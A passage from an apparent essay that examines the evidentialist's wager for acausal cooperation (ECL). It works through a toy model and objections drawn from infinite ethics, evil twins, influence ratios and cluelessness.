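|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | as in the original model | $9.33 | $0.97 | about 9.4% |
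| 10 million | as in the original model | $102.03 | $0.97 | about 0.9% |
| 1 million | one tenth of the original | $0.06 | $0.97 | about 94% |
| 10 million | one tenth of the original | $9.33 | $0.97 | about 9.4% |

Cooperating costs you 97 cents through your own act whichever theory is right. In the original model, if EDT is right, cooperating also gains you a net $10.30 through other agents. That gain is proportional to the expected number of agents you influence, so if you expect to influence ten times as many, you need only a tenth of the credence in EDT to favor cooperating.

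Chi and Aldred write that the absolute level of influence on each agent stops mattering once the population is large enough. This is true for someone who accepts EDT, because nearly all the value of either choice then comes from other agents, and scaling the influence on all of them by the same factor doesn't change how the choices rank. But the expected number of agents influenced still matters to someone hedging between EDT and CDT, because it determines whether the possible acausal gain is large enough to justify the causal loss.

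A larger population raises the stakes under EDT, which strengthens the case for cooperating only if EDT favours cooperating. If DiGiovanni's doubts are justified, EDT could favour defecting, and a larger population would then strengthen the case for defecting.

### What the gain might be worth

The explainer's companion FAQ offers the wager to readers who are no longer fully confident in CDT but haven't accepted an alternative. According to the wager, even a small credence in EDT should lead them to follow EDT in practice. The wager is a fallback in the FAQ, which also gives arguments against CDT and treats very high confidence in it as unjustified.

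The FAQ also reports a rough estimate that Oesterheld gave in conversation. He thinks that acting on ECL is about as valuable for his values as ignoring it and having 1.5 to 5 times the resources. This compares a universe where all the agents who face a decision like his act on ECL with one where none of them do, but those who share his values have that many times the resources.

The toy model gives a result near the bottom of this range. With a million agents, cooperating is worth 1.44 times as much as defecting, and with a billion it is worth about 1.5 times as much. But the credence in EDT that a hedger needs in order to cooperate falls from 9.4 percent with a million agents to about 0.01 percent with a billion, because the stakes under EDT rise to about $10,300 while those under CDT stay at 97 cents.

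## Objections to the hedging reply

### Tiny credences and tiny influences

The wager looks less credible as this threshold falls. In a world of a trillion agents, you would have to cooperate in the toy model even if your credence in EDT were only about one in ten million. This resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises you an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. You don't believe him, but he can always name a reward large enough to make paying worthwhile in expectation.

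ECL's proponents accept the objection that the wager relies on a tiny probability when it comes from someone who is very confident in CDT and would act on ECL only because of the wager. But they think nobody should be that confident. A 10 or 20 percent credence in non-causal theories isn't tiny, and even in the million-agent model, 9.4 percent is enough. This reply depends on the arguments for and against CDT, so someone who has weighed them and is still nearly certain of CDT can reasonably ignore the wager.

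Chi and Aldred deny that having a tiny influence on each agent has the structure of a mugging. Suppose EDT is right and your cooperating raises each of a million agents' chance of cooperating by 1 in 1,000. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. You shouldn't expect any particular ball to be blue, but the box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue ones. It would be like a mugging only if all the balls had to be the same colour, so that you had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million blue balls and otherwise got none.

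For a similar reason, Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that altruists who accept EDT must in practice be neutral about risk. You might prefer saving one person for certain to a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. But if enough correlated agents face the same choice and their gambles are independent, gambling will almost certainly save more people in total.

Uncertainty about decision theory doesn't average out in this way, because if CDT is right, it is right for everyone. So you could still be cautious about the wager. One of Wilkinson's examples of risk aversion squares the probability of doing better. If you square your credence in EDT before weighing the stakes, the credence you need in the million-agent model rises from 9.4 percent to about 31 percent. With a billion agents, you need only about 1 percent even after squaring, so moderate caution weakens the wager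 but doesn't defeat it.

### Whether to hedge at all

MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that two of their arguments for hedging, the empty box and the $5 book, show only that what you ought to do depends, in some sense, on your uncertainty. Only their argument from cases with unequal stakes, such as the stick of gum and the million doses, directly supports hedging.

The main alternative is My Favourite Theory, which tells you to act on whichever theory you find most likely. If you are 51 percent confident in CDT, you take the gum, even though a million lives are at stake under EDT. That is hard to accept, but MacAskill and colleagues concede that you shouldn't give it zero credence. You then need a way to choose between hedging and My Favourite Theory. If you are uncertain about how to make that choice too, you face an infinite regress.

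The toy model shows why you can't simply hedge again. Suppose your credence in EDT is 20 percent. If you hedge, cooperating has a weighted advantage of $1.09. Under My Favourite Theory, you follow CDT, and cooperating costs 97 cents. If you divide your credence equally between these two approaches and average the results, cooperating comes out 6 cents ahead. But averaging is itself a form of hedging, and someone who also uses My Favourite Theory to choose between the approaches has no reason to do it.

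It is also unclear what "ought" means here. Philosophers who discuss moral uncertainty often distinguish what you morally ought to do, which depends on the true moral theory, from what you rationally ought to do when you don't know which theory is true. EDT and CDT are already theories of what you rationally ought to do, so we can't draw the same distinction for them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that an altruist could treat evidential and causal utilitarianism as two moral theories, but this won't cover every case of uncertainty between EDT and CDT.

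"The Evidentialist's Wager" calls the regress a major challenge, assumes that it has some solution, and defends only the conditional conclusion that if you ought to hedge, you should generally do what EDT recommends. The objection therefore survives, so a causal decision theorist can reject hedging and ignore ECL without contradicting the paper. But they then have to accept My Favourite Theory's verdict about the gum or find another alternative to hedging.

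### Whether the scale favours EDT

Even someone willing to hedge might object to measuring both theories on one scale, because the stakes under EDT then grow with the number of correlated agents while the stakes under CDT stay the same. MacAskill and colleagues consider a parallel case with two moral theories. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. Suppose you set their scales so that they agree about a world with one person. In a world of n people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare is then n times as valuable under total utilitarianism as under average utilitarianism. Anyone hedging between the two would almost always follow the total view, and some philosophers think this is a good reason to reject that way of comparing them.

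The reply is that average utilitarianism can never have the higher stakes on that scale, whereas CDT sometimes has higher stakes than EDT on the scale they share. The example given is the evil twin case, where $10,000 is at stake under CDT and $4,800 under EDT.

This example doesn't fully answer the objection that EDT nearly always dominates in a large world, since MacAskill and colleagues expect cases like Evil Twin to be rare. Their original argument for a shared scale is more convincing. Average and total utilitarianism need an exchange rate because they disagree about how good outcomes are, but EDT and CDT have no such disagreement. To make their stakes equal in the toy model, you would have to treat a dollar under EDT as worth about 10 cents under CDT, or about a hundredth of a cent with a billion agents. There is no obvious reason why the value of a dollar to charity should depend on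 the size of the universe, so the objection fails.

### Agents who do the opposite

Some agents may be anti-correlated with you, so your taking one box is evidence that they will take both. In Moral Newcomb, an anti-correlated agent lowers EDT's stakes by as much as an equally strongly correlated agent raises them. If the two kinds were exactly balanced, counting you among the correlated agents, EDT would be indifferent and CDT's preference would determine your choice. If anti-correlated agents were in the majority, EDT would favour taking both boxes.

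MacAskill and colleagues point out that the second possibility isn't a counterexample to the wager, because you would still be following EDT, which would recommend something unexpected. They also think that correlated agents are probably much more common, and Wilkinson explains why more fully. You know many people who reason roughly as you do. They often choose differently, but your choosing something is rarely evidence that they won't choose it. Unless your position is very unusual, the same should be true of agents you have never met. This ordinary inductive inference seems good enough to answer the objection.

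### Infinite worlds

Wilkinson suspects that we should give a high probability, perhaps more than one half, to cosmological theories that imply infinitely many agents correlated with you. On these theories, infinitely many copies of you save ten lives each if you take one box in Moral Newcomb, and one life each if you take both. These totals are equal in standard infinite arithmetic, so EDT seems indifferent between the two choices.

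MacAskill and colleagues answer with a rule called Expected Catching Up, under which one act is better than another if it has the higher expected value within every region centred on you beyond some size. As the region grows, it takes in more correlated agents, so EDT's stakes increase without limit while CDT's stay at one life. Any credence in EDT above zero is then enough for the wager. The choice of scale no longer matters, because EDT's stakes in a large enough region will outweigh any finite exchange rate. This strengthens the comparison with Pascal's mugging for anyone nearly certain of CDT.

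Expected Catching Up conflicts with Pareto, a very plausible principle which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and everyone is equally well off in both. If you rearrange the universe so that the people saved by anti-correlated agents are closer to you than the people saved by correlated ones, nobody's welfare changes, but the rule now favours taking both boxes. The philosopher Amanda Askell argues that keeping Pareto along with some other plausible assumptions means accepting that many infinite worlds can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that if you want to avoid widespread incomparability, you will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

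Infinite ethics is a problem for everyone, as ECL's defenders reply, but it is more serious for EDT here. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more person and leaves everyone else as they were, so Pareto is enough to show it is better. Under EDT, you have to compare infinitely many lives with infinitely many others, which requires a disputed rule. So the wager works in infinite worlds only with an extra assumption that CDT doesn't need here.

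### Twins with opposed values

An agent can also reason exactly as you do but want the opposite, which makes it your "evil twin". The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. If so, whatever makes good reasoning common need not make your values common, and you could have as many evil twins as twins who share your values.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that with so many correlated agents, it would be a striking coincidence if their effects lowered EDT's stakes. A large imbalance in either direction would raise them. But the stakes under EDT depend on what you expect, and an imbalance doesn't raise them if you have no idea which way it goes. Suppose that in Moral Newcomb, either good twins outnumber evil twins by 10,000 or the reverse, and your choice shifts the probability of each twin's choice by 1 percentage point. The surplus is worth 880 lives if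 the twins are good and minus 880 if they are evil. If you think these are equally likely, they cancel out, and EDT's stakes return to 8.8 lives.

You therefore need at least a weak reason to expect more good twins. With 1 percent credence in EDT, the wager requires stakes of 99 lives, which you reach once you are a little over 55 percent confident that the surplus is good. If the surplus is a million, 50.1 percent confidence is enough.

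There are some reasons to expect agents who reason like you to share your values. You are one example of an agent with both. Oesterheld expects evolved agents mostly to agree that happiness is better than suffering, even if they disagree about things like what colour to paint a room. Ways of making decisions may also tend to go together with particular values. These considerations are probably enough to save the wager, but the last one is a problem for ECL, because if agents who reason like you tend to share your values, you may have no need to trade with many of those you influence.

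### When EDT favours defecting

The wager supports whatever EDT recommends, and EDT need not recommend cooperating. Let a be your acausal influence on each agent who shares your values, and b your influence on each agent who doesn't. Let s be the share of agents who have your values, and g the number of dollars a cooperator produces for every dollar a defector produces. In a very large version of the toy model, EDT favours cooperating only if

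b / a > (1 − g × s) / (g × (1 − s)).

With the original figures, s = 0.01 and g = 3, the ratio must be above about 0.33. In the million-agent model it must be above about 0.34, because your own dollar still matters. Larger gains from trade lower the required ratio. If cooperators produced $10 each, a ratio of about 0.09 would be enough.

Suppose the ratio is only 0.1, so that b is 0.0002 instead of 0.001. Defecting is still worth $21.00 under EDT, but cooperating is now worth $6.57. Both theories then favour defecting, so hedging between them doesn't change the decision.

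If you think b is either 0.001 or 0.0002, you need to be about 61 percent confident in the higher figure for EDT to favour cooperating. Someone hedging with 20 percent credence in EDT needs to be about 77 percent confident. In a world of a billion agents, both requirements fall to about 57 percent, and adding more agents barely lowers them further, so a large population can compensate for doubts about EDT but not about b.

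In *Why I think ECL shouldn’t make you update your cause prio*, Jim argues that the ratio is probably low. When two agents' decisions are linked, the most likely explanation is a shared origin, such as similar genes or experiences, which also tends to produce similar values. Jim imagines Alice playing a prisoner's dilemma after lunch. Her choice is much more likely to match that of her pre-lunch self than that of a random agent elsewhere in the multiverse who also accepts superrationality. Jim thinks accepting the same decision theory isn't enough to link agents' decisions, because they must also process evidence in similar ways and have received compatible evidence.

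Jim adds that these links are fragile. A change of mood, or hearing an argument from a different person, might break the link between Alice and a slightly different version of herself. But this fragility also weakens her influence on agents who share her values. If it reduces both kinds of influence by the same proportion, their ratio doesn't change, and cooperating can still be better in a large world. The argument from shared origins is more damaging because it gives a reason for the two kinds of influence to differ.

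Chi and Aldred give some reasons for optimism. Even if no way of reasoning is objectively correct, successful agents may converge on methods that work. Agents also don't need to have the same options. In one of their examples, A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. Nobody can repay the agent who helps them. But if all three reason alike and see the choice as keeping or giving, A's giving is evidence that C will give, so A can expect $7 instead of $1.

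However, the agents in this example know that they make decisions in very similar ways, which is what Jim doubts about distant strangers. Chi thinks the real ratio is high enough for cooperation, while DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide humans or early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too. Nobody has measured the ratio, and it is hard to see how anyone could. This is the most serious objection for someone who already accepts hedging, because if it is right, the wager gives no support to ECL even when all its premises are true.

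### When no probability seems justified

You might also think that the evidence is too poor to justify any particular probability for the higher ratio. Philosophers call this kind of deep uncertainty *cluelessness*, and some represent it with a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

In the toy model with a billion agents, cooperating is better than defecting by about $10,300 under EDT if b is 0.001, and worse by about $13,460 if b is 0.0002. Suppose you can't narrow b down any further and your credence in EDT is 10 percent. The weighted value of cooperating then lies anywhere between a gain of about $1,030 and a loss of about $1,350. Under CDT alone, cooperating was a definite loss of 97 cents. Because hedging gives so much weight to EDT's stakes, your uncertainty about acausal effects makes the overall verdict uncertain too.

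ECL's proponents answer that ignoring ECL doesn't remove the uncertainty, because if acausal influence matters, your choices have unpredictable acausal effects whether or not you intend to cooperate. This is a fair reply to someone who treats defecting as a safe default under EDT. Jim recommends pursuing your own values until you have good evidence for doing otherwise, but in the toy model with a billion agents, following that policy also influences more than 200,000 others in expectation. However, the reply gives you no reason to cooperate, because it shows only that EDT may not favour either choice.

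You could instead set aside the possibilities that leave you clueless and act on those where you know what to do. Here, that means following CDT and defecting. ECL's proponents are uncomfortable with this, since always assuming that the world is one you can understand would commit you to many other strange bets. They also regard cluelessness as a general problem for altruists. Many ordinary causal effects are hard to foresee, especially over long periods, and there may be consequences no one has thought of.

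CDT can't break the tie either. The 97 cents would decide the matter only if EDT were exactly indifferent, but here the range runs from minus $1,350 to plus $1,030, which still includes zero after you add or subtract a dollar. The wager doesn't include a rule for choosing between options you can't rank, so it doesn't settle whether a small, definite causal loss should count when the possible acausal effects are so much larger.
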